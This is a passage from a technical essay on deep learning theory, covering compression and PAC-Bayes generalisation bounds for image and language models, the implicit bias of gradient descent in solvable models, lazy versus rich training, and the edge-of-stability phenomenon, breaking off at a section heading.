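The no-free-lunch theorem implies that no method predicts well on every problem. Suppose inputs are three bits long, so there are eight possible inputs, and training reveals the labels (0 or 1) of five of them. Eight rules fit those five labels, one for each way of labelling the other three inputs. On each unseen input, four of the rules give 0 and four give 1, so any prediction is wrong for half of them. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the general result that if all ways of assigning k labels to the inputs are equally likely, every algorithm has an expected error of (k − 1)/k on unseen inputs. For ten labels that is 90 per cent, the same as random guessing.

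By the no-free-lunch theorem, a method can beat guessing on some problems only if it does worse than guessing on others. Those others need not include any problem people care about, so a method that is good with photographs can also be good with text. When all rules are equally likely, the labels already seen carry no information about the rest, and nearly every rule is a table of random entries. Fewer than one rule in 1,000 has a description more than ten bits shorter than the table itself. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) therefore argues that the theorem's practical relevance depends on how real problems are distributed and how well a method's preferences match them. It also cites results showing that preferring rules with short descriptions is enough for learning when the data have short descriptions too.

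### A bound that depends on the function found

The countable-hypothesis bound builds such a preference into the guarantee. Before seeing the data, the analyst gives every function h a weight P(h), with all the weights adding up to at most 1. This set of weights is the prior. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

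*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, a 2025 position paper by Wilson, gives a short proof. For a single function, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of an excess of at least t to e^(−2nt²). Each function h gets its own t, chosen so that this limit equals P(h)·δ, and solving for t produces the square root above. The probability that the bound fails for at least one function is no more than the sum of these limits, which is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds for all functions at once, including whichever one training finds. The class can be as large as you like, but functions with a low weight get a loose bound.

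One way to set the weights is to fix a code that writes each function as a string of bits, and to halve the weight for every extra bit. For a network that compresses to C bits,

ln(1/P(h)) ≤ C·ln 2 + 2·ln C,

where the last term covers the cost of marking where the string ends. Take δ = 0.05 and n = 50,000, which is the size of the training set in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. With C = 8,000, or one kilobyte, the right-hand side is about 5,563. Adding ln(1/δ), which is about 3, and dividing by 100,000 gives 0.0557, whose square root is about 0.24. The true error is then at most 24 percentage points above the training error.

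Storing 1.65 million parameters at 32 bits each takes 52.8 million bits. The same formula gives a gap of about 19, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Even with no training errors, a network trained on 50,000 examples must compress to less than about 18 kilobytes for the bound to fall below 1.

The formula also shows why the bound is useless for random labels. Running a network that fits the training labels on the training images recovers those labels. Random labels from ten classes carry about 3.3 bits each, or 166,000 bits for 50,000 images, so a network that fits them almost certainly needs at least about that many bits in any code fixed beforehand. The bound then allows a gap of at least √(½·ln 10), or about 1.07, whatever the number of examples. For a network that fits its data, the bound can be useful only if the labels have some pattern that the code can express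 briefly.

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend this from one function to a distribution Q over functions, which may depend on the training data. In the version given by Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, the average gap for functions drawn from Q is at most

√((KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1)).

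KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q departs from the prior P. Suppose the prior spreads its weight evenly over 2^8000 networks, and 2^3000 of these fit the data equally well. If Q puts all its weight on one of the networks that fit, KL(Q‖P) is 8,000·ln 2, or 8,000 bits, and the bound on the gap is 0.24, as before. If Q spreads its weight evenly over all of them, KL(Q‖P) falls to 5,000·ln 2 and the bound falls to 0.19. A network therefore gets a better bound if many of its neighbours in parameter space fit the data as well as it does.

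### Bounds for image networks

Compressing an ordinary trained network to a kilobyte would usually ruin its accuracy, so Lotfi and colleagues trained networks in a compressible form. They set the parameters to θ₀ + A·w, where θ₀ is a random starting point, A is a fixed random matrix and w is a much shorter list of numbers. A random seed reproduces θ₀ and A, so only w needs storing. Training adjusts w and rounds its entries to a few shared values, which a standard code packs into as few bits as possible. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, their best bound came from a network of 0.38 kilobytes.

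The table gives their upper limits on the true error, each with 95 per cent confidence.

| Images | Prior fixed without these data | Prior trained on part of the data | Error from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (10 classes) | 11.6% | 1.4% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 58.2% | 16.6% | 90% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 94.6% | 44.4% | 99% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 93.5% | 40.9% | 99.9% |

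Earlier bounds were much weaker. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) gave the first meaningful guarantees for networks of practical size, but described them as far from tight. Its upper bound on the error rate for ImageNet was 96.5 per cent.

Wilson, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, cites the 16.6 per cent for CIFAR-10 as an example of how tight these bounds can be. That figure depends on a prior trained on CIFAR-10 itself. The researchers trained a network on one part of the training data, centred the prior on the result and computed the bound from the other part. This is valid because the prior does not depend on the data used for the bound. But Lotfi and colleagues found that nearly all the learning then happens while the prior is being trained. The divergence between Q and P falls almost to zero, and the bound becomes little more than Hoeffding's inequality applied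 to held-out images. It certifies that the network does well on new images but does not explain why. Lotfi and colleagues argue that only a prior fixed independently of the data can account for the whole of learning, which makes 58.2 per cent the relevant figure for CIFAR-10.

A prior can also come from other data. Starting from a network trained on ImageNet lowered the CIFAR-10 bound to 35.1 per cent. This bound covers only the adaptation to CIFAR-10 and leaves the quality of the starting network unexplained.

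### Bounds for language models

Language models pose two further problems: the tokens in a text are not independent, and the loss on a single token has no upper limit. Early bounds treated whole documents as the independent examples. Because there are far fewer documents than tokens, getting a meaningful bound required compressing the models so much that they wrote ungrammatical text. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) used tokens as the examples instead. They compared the loss on each token with the expected loss given the preceding text. These differences tend to cancel out over a long text, even though the tokens are dependent. To cap the loss, they mixed a small probability for every token in the vocabulary into the model's predictions.

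This gave meaningful bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, once their parameters were rounded to between 2 and 4 bits each. At 2 bits per parameter, the model takes up 140 billion bits, while the dataset has 1.2 trillion tokens. The square root in the bound, which multiplies the range of possible losses, is then about 0.2.

The guarantee limits the average loss a model would have if the next token were drawn again after each passage in the dataset. It does not cover new passages. Lotfi and colleagues argue that many passages have several plausible continuations, so a model cannot keep this loss low by memorising the ones it saw. They also estimated the loss for GPT-2 models of different sizes, using LLaMA2-7B to generate the new tokens, and found a correlation of about 98 per cent with accuracy on other tasks. This is evidence that the loss is informative,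 but the theorem does not cover those tasks.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) tightened the token-level bound by accounting for how much the loss varies from token to token. It considered models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. In its worked example, with 3 bits per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the gap is at most about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). The training loss is about 2 nats, so the bound puts the loss on fresh tokens at no more than about 3.8, well below the 11 or so from uniform guessing. But the bound would still allow the typical probability of the right token on fresh tokens to be a sixth of what it was in training. The gap observed in practice, when a model sees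 each text only once or a few times, is extremely small compared with the rest of the loss.

Finzi and colleagues' bound improves with scale. On Pythia, a family of openly documented models, the variation in loss fell as models grew, and so did the damage from rounding the parameters. They also estimated how much information a model takes from its data. For each token, they took the loss when training first reached it and subtracted the finished model's loss, then added up the differences. This total grew roughly as the square root of the number of parameters. Since the number of tokens grew in proportion to the parameters, the information per token fell. For the sizes they tested, however, counting stored bits gave a tighter bound.

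The closest match between a bound and measured performance concerns a later stage of training. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) studied training that rewards a language model for answers that a program can check. They first trained a version of Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, using many adjustable numbers. They then trained a second copy to imitate that version using a very small update, and rounded the update's entries to five possible values. A bound of this kind depends only on the final function, so the larger version used to find it adds nothing to the bit count. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the measured accuracy, and above the accuracy of the original model.

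Here the prior is centred on the original model, Qwen3.5-4B, so the bound's complexity penalty counts only what the update added, not what the model had already learned. The proof requires the prior to be independent of the tasks used to compute the bound. Some of those tasks came from public collections, and this condition would fail if the original model had been trained on them.

### Whether simplicity explains generalisation

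Wilson argues that these old frameworks already account for the supposedly mysterious behaviour of deep learning. On this view, a learner can use an extremely flexible class of functions if it has a soft preference for simple ones among those that fit. Wilson's example is a polynomial with many terms and a penalty that increases with the power of x. It fits simple data with the low powers and uses the high powers only when the low ones are not enough, so it can fit pure noise and still predict well when there is a pattern. Wilson argues that neural networks behave similarly, with compressed size as the measure of simplicity. Wilson concludes that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did", but accepts that much else about it is poorly understood.

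Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this changes the meaning of simplicity. The classical theorems prove that a simple class of functions, meaning one with low capacity, leads to a small gap. The newer explanations instead call an individual function simple if it has a property such as a short description or small parameters. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects any such property to good performance on new data. They add that the length of a description depends on the code, so a function with a short description in one code can have a long one in another. They acknowledge the compression bounds but reply that these are tight only when the functions that fit the data happen to be compressible under the chosen prior, which they consider an assumption about the problem and not a consequence of the theorem.

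The proof of the countable-hypothesis bound does not assume that short codes belong to simple functions. It would still hold if the analyst assigned the short codes at random. It works because few functions can have short codes and because the analyst fixed the code before seeing the data. Fewer than 2^8001 functions have codes of 8,000 bits or less, while there are about 2^166,096 ways to label 50,000 images with ten classes. If the labels were random, the chance that any of these functions fitted them all would be below one in 2^158,000. When one of them does fit, luck is not a credible explanation. This is the classical argument about small classes, applied to the class of functions with short codes.

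But the bound holds without assuming that the world is simple. Given a trained network's compressed size and training error, the bound limits its true error for any prior fixed before training. As Wilson points out, a badly chosen prior makes the bound loose but never false. We need an assumption about the problem only to predict, before training, that a compressible network will fit the data. The bounds therefore explain why a compressible network that fits its data also does well on new data, but not why gradient descent finds such a network for photographs or text. Finzi and colleagues infer from the training curve that the model contains little information, and they acknowledge that they do not explain why the curve has that shape.

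Wilson also answers the complaint about codes. Switching programming languages changes the length of a function's shortest description by at most the length of a translator between them, typically a few kilobytes. This is negligible for a language model trained on terabytes of text, but for CIFAR-10, ten extra kilobytes would raise the gap in the worked example from 0.24 to about 0.78.

The choice of prior therefore matters, and for image networks the architecture determines much of it. Lotfi and colleagues compared a convolutional network, which applies the same small filter across the whole image, with a plain fully connected network of the same size (500,000 parameters). On CIFAR-10 the convolutional network was more compressible and had the better bound. When they shuffled the pixels, destroying the relation between neighbours, it lost this advantage and had the worse bound. So the prior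 gives more weight to functions that suit natural images, because people designed the architecture for images. Engineers have also been refining architectures on CIFAR-10 for years, so even a prior that uses none of its images directly may depend on them indirectly.

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, used the 2022 compression method to compute bounds after training on datasets of different sizes. The complexity term KL(Q‖P) hardly changed as the data grew, on either MNIST or CIFAR-10. The compressed network's training error was large and rose towards its test error. The original networks make almost no training errors, so much of the bound's apparent accuracy came from mistakes that compression introduced. The ImageNet result is consistent with this, because with 1.28 million images, a network of 46 kilobytes, about the size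 Lotfi and colleagues reached, has a complexity term of roughly 0.3, so more than half of the 93.5 per cent limit must be training error.

Other measures tracked test error less well. Zhang and Louis trained a standard image network on pictures of clothing and computed its path norm, a measure of weight size used in some bounds. On small training sets, switching the optimiser from SGD with momentum to Adam at the same learning rate reduced the path norm from about 100,000 to about 0.1, while the test error barely changed. A widely used PAC-Bayes measure was steadier, but its values for MNIST and CIFAR-10 were nearly the same, even though CIFAR-10 is much harder.

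They had more success with a bound based on the probability that random parameters produce a function that fits the training data, which the later discussion of the volume hypothesis also covers. This bound ranked the datasets correctly and tracked how performance improved with more data. It is computed without a trained network, so it cannot show what a particular optimiser contributes, and the approximation used to compute it leaves out the learning of new internal features. Its success suggests that the architecture's bias towards certain functions explains a good deal of the performance on these small image collections. It is weaker evidence about language models, where learned features may matter more.

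### The same-source assumption

Every guarantee above assumes that new data come from the same source as the training data. Usually, this means that all examples, old and new, are drawn independently from one fixed probability distribution. Hoeffding's inequality requires the independence, and the true error is an average over that distribution. The token-level bounds relax independence but still assume that each new token comes from the process that produced the training text.

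If the source of the data changes, the guarantee covers only the inputs that still come from the original source. Suppose a bound limits the error to 24 per cent, and a tenth of the inputs in use come from elsewhere. The network may be wrong on all of that tenth, so the limit for the mixture rises to 0.9 × 24 + 10, or about 32 per cent. Zhu and colleagues state that their bounds fail under such a shift unless labelled examples from the new source are available. If nobody used those examples to choose the network, Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee directly from them, regardless of the network's compressed size.

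When every input is positive, the one-neuron network can fit the data perfectly with a ReLU, with no activation function, or with an absolute value. These fits differ only on negative inputs, which never enter the average, so no bound of this kind can distinguish between them.

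## Which solution gradient descent picks in cases that can be solved exactly

The compression bounds do not explain why gradient descent finds a compressible network when many others fit the same examples. Implicit bias is a tendency to reach some solutions over others that fit equally well, caused by the training method or the architecture rather than the loss. Researchers can calculate it exactly in a few simple models.

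### One data point and two weights

Suppose we train a linear model with two weights, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, on a single example, x = (1, 2), with correct output y = 5. Every pair with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits it perfectly, including (5, 0), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 2.5). With the loss ½(f − y)², the gradient is (f − y)·(1, 2), so every step moves the weights along the direction of x. If the weights start at zero, they remain a multiple of (1, 2), and the only multiple that fits is (1, 2) itself. Although the loss has no term that favors short weight vectors, this is the shortest of the perfect fits, because the line of fits is at right angles to x.

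The same argument works with more examples. Each step is a weighted sum of the inputs, and Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) use this in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* to show that the only perfect fit that gradient descent can reach from zero is the shortest one. From another start, it reaches the fit nearest to that start. Starting at (3, 0), for example, it ends at (3.4, 0.8). Random batches and momentum do not change the result, but Adam does. Starting from zero, Adam moves both weights by equal steps, so they end near (1.67, 1.67).

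Suppose the model stores each weight as a square, w₁ = u₁² and w₂ = u₂², and training adjusts u₁ and u₂. The model can still represent all the fits listed above, but the slope for each u is proportional to u, so a weight grows faster the larger it is. With very small steps, w₂'s growth factor is always the square of w₁'s. If both weights start at 0.0001, w₂ grows about 25,000-fold, to 2.49, while w₁ grows only 158-fold, to 0.016. As their starting value shrinks towards zero, the trained weights tend to (0, 2.5).

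Gunasekar and colleagues proved the general version, that if the limit exists and fits the data, it has the smallest possible sum of weights. That sum is 2.5 for (0, 2.5) and 3 for (1, 2). For the new input (1, 0), the plain model predicts 1 and the squared model predicts almost 0, though both have essentially zero loss. Which prediction is better depends on the rule behind the data. Preferring a small sum helps when only a few inputs matter. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) reports that if r out of d inputs matter, the number of examples needed is proportional to r·log d for the fit with the smallest sum, while it is proportional to d for the shortest fit.

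### Lazy and rich training

Woodworth and colleagues also solved the squared model for every starting scale. In their version, each weight is the difference of two squares, so weights can be negative, and all the parameters start at the same value α, which makes the initial output zero. Gradient descent with very small steps then ends at

wᵢ = 2α² sinh(xᵢν),

where ν is the number that makes the model fit the example. (With several examples, a combination of the inputs replaces xᵢν.) The function sinh is almost a straight line near zero and grows exponentially further out. When α is large, ν is small and the weights are nearly proportional to the inputs, as in the plain linear model. When α is small, the largest input takes nearly everything. For the example above, the formula gives these results:

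| Starting value α | Learned weights | Prediction for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (1.00, 2.00) | 1.00 |
| 1 | (0.92, 2.04) | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | (0.66, 2.17) | 0.66 |
| 0.1 | (0.16, 2.42) | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | (0.02, 2.49) | 0.02 |

At α = 10, no parameter changes by more than about half a per cent during training. This is lazy training, in which the neural tangent kernel stays almost constant. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) showed that essentially any model can train this way if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough factor. At α = 0.01, one parameter grows 158-fold and the kernel changes completely. This is rich training, or feature learning. In a network with hidden layers, the hidden neurons' responses to a given input stay nearly fixed in lazy training and adapt to the data in rich training.

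Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden ReLU neurons learned to imitate one with three. When the larger network's output was multiplied by 0.1, its neurons' weight vectors grew and rotated until they clustered around the directions of the three target neurons. With a factor of 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell.

The scale of the initial weights also affects which function a ReLU network learns. Woodworth and colleagues trained networks with 10,000 hidden neurons on a handful of points in the plane. The learned function joined the points with straight lines when the initial weights were small, and was a smooth curve resembling a cubic spline when they were large. The curve's shape also depended on the relative scale of the two layers.

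On MNIST, they trained a network with one hidden layer of 5,000 neurons from starting weights at many scales, tuning the learning rate for each scale. Every network labelled all the training images correctly. The test error was about 1.4 per cent for starting weights up to twice the standard size, and about 2.4 per cent for weights at least 50 times the standard size. Training only the output layer, which keeps the features fixed, gave 2.7 per cent. On this task, most of the benefit of training the hidden layer disappeared when training was lazy.

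Starting with very small parameters slows training, because the point where all parameters are zero is a saddle and gradient descent takes longer to leave it. In the two-layer squared model, α may have to be exponentially small for the result to be close to the fit with the smallest sum. With three or more layers, a polynomially small α is enough, so depth makes the rich behaviour easier to reach. Woodworth and colleagues found that the standard starting scale lies close to the boundary between the two kinds of training, which may be a good compromise between speed and performance.

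They also checked whether gradient descent always finds the perfect fit nearest to its starting parameters. It does in the plain linear model, but in the squared model it does so only in the limits of very large and very small α.

According to Simon and colleagues, as a network's layers become infinitely wide, it trains lazily if its last-layer weights shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the width, but learns features if they shrink in proportion to one over the width. Engineers use a version of the second rule, the Maximal Update Parameterization (μP), to tune the learning rate on a narrow network, which takes less compute to train, and reuse it on a wide one. The change from lazy to rich training is gradual in some models and abrupt in others, according to a review by Huang and Deng (2026), *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*.

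### The maximum-margin separator

Classification needs a separate analysis because its usual loss may have no minimum. Suppose the labels y are +1 and −1, the model's output f is linear, and the loss on each example is log(1 + e^(−y·f)). If some weights classify every example correctly, doubling them lowers the loss, so the weights grow without limit under gradient descent. Their direction still converges, and the predicted labels depend only on that direction.

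Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin separator, the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training example. In one of their test datasets, the nearest positive examples are (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5), and the nearest negative examples are (−0.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, −0.5). The weights turn towards the direction (1, 1), which puts the boundary √2 away from all four points.

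This happens because, once the model classifies an example correctly by a wide margin, the example's contribution to the gradient is roughly proportional to e^(−y·f). An example with y·f = 10 contributes about 22,000 times as much as one of similar size with y·f = 20. In the long run, almost the whole gradient comes from the examples nearest to the boundary, which are the ones that define the maximum-margin separator. Unlike the results for squared loss, the proof holds for any starting point, provided that the learning rate is small enough. However, it requires a loss that falls off exponentially. Later work found that for losses that fall off as a power of the output, the direction of the weights does not converge to the same separator.

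The direction of the weights converges very slowly. After t steps, the loss is proportional to 1/t, but the distance between the current direction and the final one shrinks only as 1/log t. Halving that distance requires roughly squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. This suggests a reason to continue training after the training error reaches zero. It also implies that the loss on held-out data can rise while the error rate falls, because growing weights make the remaining wrong predictions more confident.

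Soudry and colleagues observed both effects in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Between the 50th and the 4,000th pass through the data, the error on held-out images fell from 12.4 to 8.9 per cent while the loss on them rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The rise in loss is clear, but the evidence that very long training helps is weaker. By pass 400, the held-out error had already fallen to 9.1 per cent, and the network still misclassified 0.07 per cent of the training images. The last 3,600 passes lowered the held-out error by only about 0.2 percentage points.

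The theorem covers a deep ReLU network only if training adjusts a single layer, the loss goes to zero and the ReLUs eventually stop switching on and off. Later results extend it to training all the layers of homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every parameter by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. The margin is then measured relative to the size of all the parameters together, and many different parameter settings can reach the same maximum margin. The solution also depends on the optimiser. On a small two-dimensional dataset, gradient descent with and without momentum approached the maximum-margin separator, but Adam's solution still pointed in a different direction after two million passes.

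### Strong patterns first

Deep linear networks have no activation functions and can only compute linear functions, but their loss is not convex and they train like ordinary networks in some ways. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the training dynamics for networks with two weight matrices. They assumed that the input features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and chose starting weights aligned with the patterns in the data. Each pattern pairs one combination of inputs with one combination of outputs, and its strength s (a singular value) measures how strongly the two are correlated.

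Under these assumptions the patterns do not interfere with one another. The network's representation of each pattern is a product u = a·b of one number from each layer, just like the one-neuron network without its ReLU. If a and b start equal, u grows at the rate

du/dt = 2u(s − u),

with time measured in steps multiplied by the learning rate. Growth is slow when u is near zero, then fast, then slow again as u approaches s. Suppose two patterns have strengths 4 and 1 and both start at 0.001. The stronger one is half learned at time 1.04, when the weaker has reached less than 1 per cent of its final value. The weaker one is half learned at 3.45. The loss therefore falls in steps, with plateaus between them.

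Saxe and colleagues trained a nonlinear network, with tanh activation functions, on the same 32 items, each with 1,000 features, from a branching hierarchy. It learned the patterns in the same order as the linear network, with similar curves and some delay. They warned that this agreement probably depends on the problem. They also found that the learning time of deep linear networks doesn't depend on depth if the weights start as random orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths. In nonlinear networks, similar starting weights let gradients pass through many layers without vanishing or exploding. *Neural networks* (2023), a review chapter, adds that deep linear networks are good models of some self-supervised training, in which a network learns from unlabelled data.

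With enough hidden neurons, this two-layer network eventually learns every pattern and computes the same function as a one-layer model. The order of learning affects the final function only if training stops early or the data don't determine that function. Matrix completion is an example of the second case. The task is to fill in the blanks of a large table from a few known entries, which requires an assumption about the table, usually that its rank is low. The rank is the smallest number of rows that can be combined to produce every row of the table, so in a table of rank 1, all rows are multiples of a single row.

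Gradient descent on the entries directly, starting from zero, would leave every blank at zero because the blanks do not affect the loss. Gunasekar and colleagues instead wrote the table as a product, W = UUᵀ, and trained U, which amounts to training a two-layer linear network. In one experiment, they gave the model 300 random measurements of a symmetric 50 × 50 matrix of rank 2, far fewer than the matrix's 1,275 free entries. U was large enough to represent a matrix of any rank. Gradient descent with small steps, starting near zero, still recovered the matrix well.

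*Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017) conjectured that training finds the fit with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. The paper proved this only for cases where the matrices that define the measurements commute, meaning that their product is the same in any order. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019) extended the theorem to products of any number of matrices.

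The general conjecture is false. Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, constructed a 4 × 4 table with six known entries, each either 1 or 100. One perfect fit fills the blanks with 1s and 100s, and has rank 2 and a nuclear norm of 400. Another fills some of the blanks with 10,000, and has rank 1 and a nuclear norm of 20,002. As the starting values shrink toward zero, the solution gradient descent finds approaches the rank-1 fit, even though its nuclear norm is larger.

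Li and colleagues explain this with a process they call greedy low-rank learning. Near zero, each direction in the matrix grows exponentially at its own rate, so the fastest one dominates and the matrix becomes almost rank 1. Training then approaches the best rank-1 solution it can reach. If that solution fits the data, training ends there. Otherwise the solution is a saddle point, and another direction grows until the matrix has rank 2. This repeats, one rank at a time, until the solution fits the data. They proved that, under some technical conditions, gradient descent follows this sequence as the starting scale goes to zero. With three or more factors, the tendency toward low rank appears at less extreme starting scales, much as in Woodworth and colleagues' squared model.

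### The case for a mechanics of learning

In April 2026, Simon and colleagues argued that results like these are the beginnings of a scientific theory, which they call learning mechanics. They want it to predict averages and other broad statistics of training, just as physics predicts the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. The solvable cases are the first of their five lines of evidence.

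Another is the use of limits such as infinite width and depth. Many theorists treat real networks as rough approximations to infinite ones, but Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has made this precise or proved it. They also point to simple measured regularities, including neural collapse and the scaling laws that relate loss to a model's size, data and computation. In neural collapse, a classifier's last hidden layer ends up giving nearly the same response to all training images of a class, and the average responses for different classes are equally far apart.

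Their fourth line of evidence is that theory increasingly explains the settings engineers choose. For example, doubling both the batch size and the learning rate of SGD while halving the number of steps often leaves the path of training nearly unchanged. The last line of evidence is that different networks behave alike. Image generators with different architectures can produce almost identical pictures from the same random noise. As language models improve, their internal representations also become more similar to those of vision models, although this finding depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

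Some critics say that decades of work should already have produced a theory. Simon and colleagues reply that the most informative networks are recent and that experiments on them are cheap and precise. In response to calls for a theory of data instead, they say the field needs both. They agree that a model's high-level behaviour matters, and compare their programme to physics, the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of its behaviour to psychology. Some people expect AI to work out the theory before humans do. They think it more likely that human experts will stay involved, and argue that human oversight of AI requires a theory people can understand.

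Sceptics also say that the solved models are too primitive to explain a large language model. Simon and colleagues concede that a theory of language models will take a long time to build, but reply that partial theories are already useful. The evidence supports this modest claim. The effect of the starting scale carries over best to ordinary networks. The solved models predict its direction, it appears in ReLU networks on real images, and μP applies a related idea in practice. The order of learning carries over more loosely, in that ordinary networks often learn simpler functions before more complex ones.

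The exact formulas do not carry over to other settings, because they depend on the optimiser, the loss, the scale of the initial weights and how the model is parameterised. Most also assume very small steps and a perfect fit to the training data. Large language models usually train with Adam or newer optimisers and do not fit their training text perfectly, so theorems about which perfect fit training reaches do not apply to them directly. Their training still has an implicit bias, because many functions can have the same loss on the training text.

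Simon and colleagues list what remains unexplained. Real networks are nonlinear in both their inputs and their parameters, but researchers have no general solvable model with both properties. No theory reliably predicts the exponents in the scaling laws or explains why Adam and Muon train language models better than SGD does. Researchers also haven't agreed on a formal definition of a learned feature.

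The solved cases also leave open whether deep learning minimises any general measure of complexity among functions with low loss. Candidates include the length of the shortest program that computes the function, the size of the smallest circuit that does so, and the size of the weights. Researchers have identified a precise measure only in special settings, and the solved cases suggest that a general one will be hard to find. In the 4 × 4 table, the fit with the lower rank has 50 times the nuclear norm of the other, so which fit is simpler depends on the measure. In the two-weight model, the quantity that training minimises changes with the starting scale, even though the data and the available functions stay the same. A general measure would therefore have to depend on the architecture, the optimiser and the starting weights as well as on the function.

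## What measurements show about the path gradient descent takes

At the learning rates people use in practice, the parameters soon start jumping from one side of a valley in the loss to the other, and this changes where training goes. Most of the exact results for solvable models assume very small steps, which make the parameters move smoothly downhill, much like the popular picture of a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley and stopping there.

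### The stability threshold

The loss L(x) = ½Sx² is a parabola with curvature S. Its slope at x is Sx, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηS. With η = 0.01 and S = 50, every step halves x, which approaches the minimum from one side. If S is 190, the factor is −0.9, so x crosses the minimum at every step but still gets closer to it. If S is 210, the factor is −1.1, so x crosses the minimum and moves further away each time, and after 50 steps it is about 117 times as far away as when it started. The threshold between converging and diverging is S = 2/η, here 200, which matches the condition in the descent lemma.

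With many parameters, the curvature of the loss depends on the direction. The eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, give a set of perpendicular directions, and its eigenvalues give the curvature along each. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent behaves along each of these directions as it does on a separate parabola, so it converges only where the curvature is below 2/η. If the curvatures are 20 and 1, training converges at η = 0.09, where 2/η is about 22. At η = 0.11, 2/η is about 18, so training diverges along the first direction while still converging along the second. Whether training is stable therefore depends on the largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness.

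A quadratic approximates a network's loss near any one point, although the loss itself is not quadratic. In the one-neuron network, the sharpness at a perfect fit is 4(a² + b²), which is 13 at a = 1, b = 1.5 and 37 at a = 3, b = 0.5. With η = 0.1 the threshold is 20, so gradient descent can settle at the first fit but not the second. Every perfect fit has a sharpness of at least 12, so gradient descent cannot settle at any of them when η is above 1/6.

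### Sharpness rises to the threshold and stays there

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the sharpness throughout training, using the full dataset for every step. They found that it keeps rising while training is stable, which they called progressive sharpening, until it reaches 2/η, then hovers at or just above that value. The loss then fluctuates from step to step but still falls over longer periods. They named this regime the edge of stability. These results conflict with the explanation suggested by the descent lemma, that training works because the sharpness stays below 2/η.

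One of the networks had two hidden layers of 200 neurons and was trained on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. With a step size of η = 0.01, its sharpness climbed to 200, and the parameters began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction. The swings grew for about 215 steps until the loss spiked. A quadratic loss would have kept growing, but here the loss came down again and training continued.

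In another run the researchers waited until the sharpness had settled at 200, then cut the learning rate so that the threshold became 300. The sharpness started rising at once and stopped when it reached the new threshold. So the earlier learning rate had kept the sharpness from rising further.

The same pattern appeared in eleven architectures on the small CIFAR-10 subset, in a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) trained on text, and in deep linear networks. It was extreme in VGG, a standard image network, whose sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 when the steps were small enough to approximate a smooth path. Keeping training stable throughout would require a learning rate below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. Training took 329 steps at η = 0.16, where the sharpness threshold is only 12.5.

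These measurements conflict with how the descent lemma is usually applied. Cohen and colleagues also tried resetting the learning rate at every step to one divided by the sharpness, the value for which the lemma guarantees the largest drop in loss. The loss fell steadily, but a fixed learning rate of one divided by the initial sharpness did much better, even though the loss often rose during training.

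With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, however, the sharpness tends to drop at the end of training, because the loss curves very little once the network assigns high probability to the correct answers. Sharpening is also weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks, and it disappears in the infinitely wide networks of lazy training. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that sharpening is also absent when the learning rate is high enough to hold the sharpness below its starting value.

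Nobody has fully explained why sharpness rises. In the one-neuron network, training with very small steps from a = 1, b = 0.5 raises sharpness from 5 to about 12.4 because both weights grow. Simon and colleagues report proofs of progressive sharpening for deep linear networks, but no quantitative explanation for realistic nonlinear ones.

### Why training does not diverge

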